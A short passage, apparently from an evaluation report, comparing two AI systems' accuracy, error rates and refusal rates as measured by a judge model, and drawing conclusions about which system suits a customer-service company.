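A reader of the fuller report can conclude that the systems are probably similar in accuracy, though B could be ahead by up to 8 percentage points or A by up to 6. The evidence that they fail differently is stronger. According to judge Y, which caught about nine in ten wrong answers from each system, A answers 23% of the questions wrongly and B 15%, while B refuses more often. A company that would rather pass a customer to a human agent than give a wrong answer should choose B. A company that cares only about the share of correct answers would need a larger test to choose, because even labelling all 500 questions would leave an interval of about ±4 percentage points.
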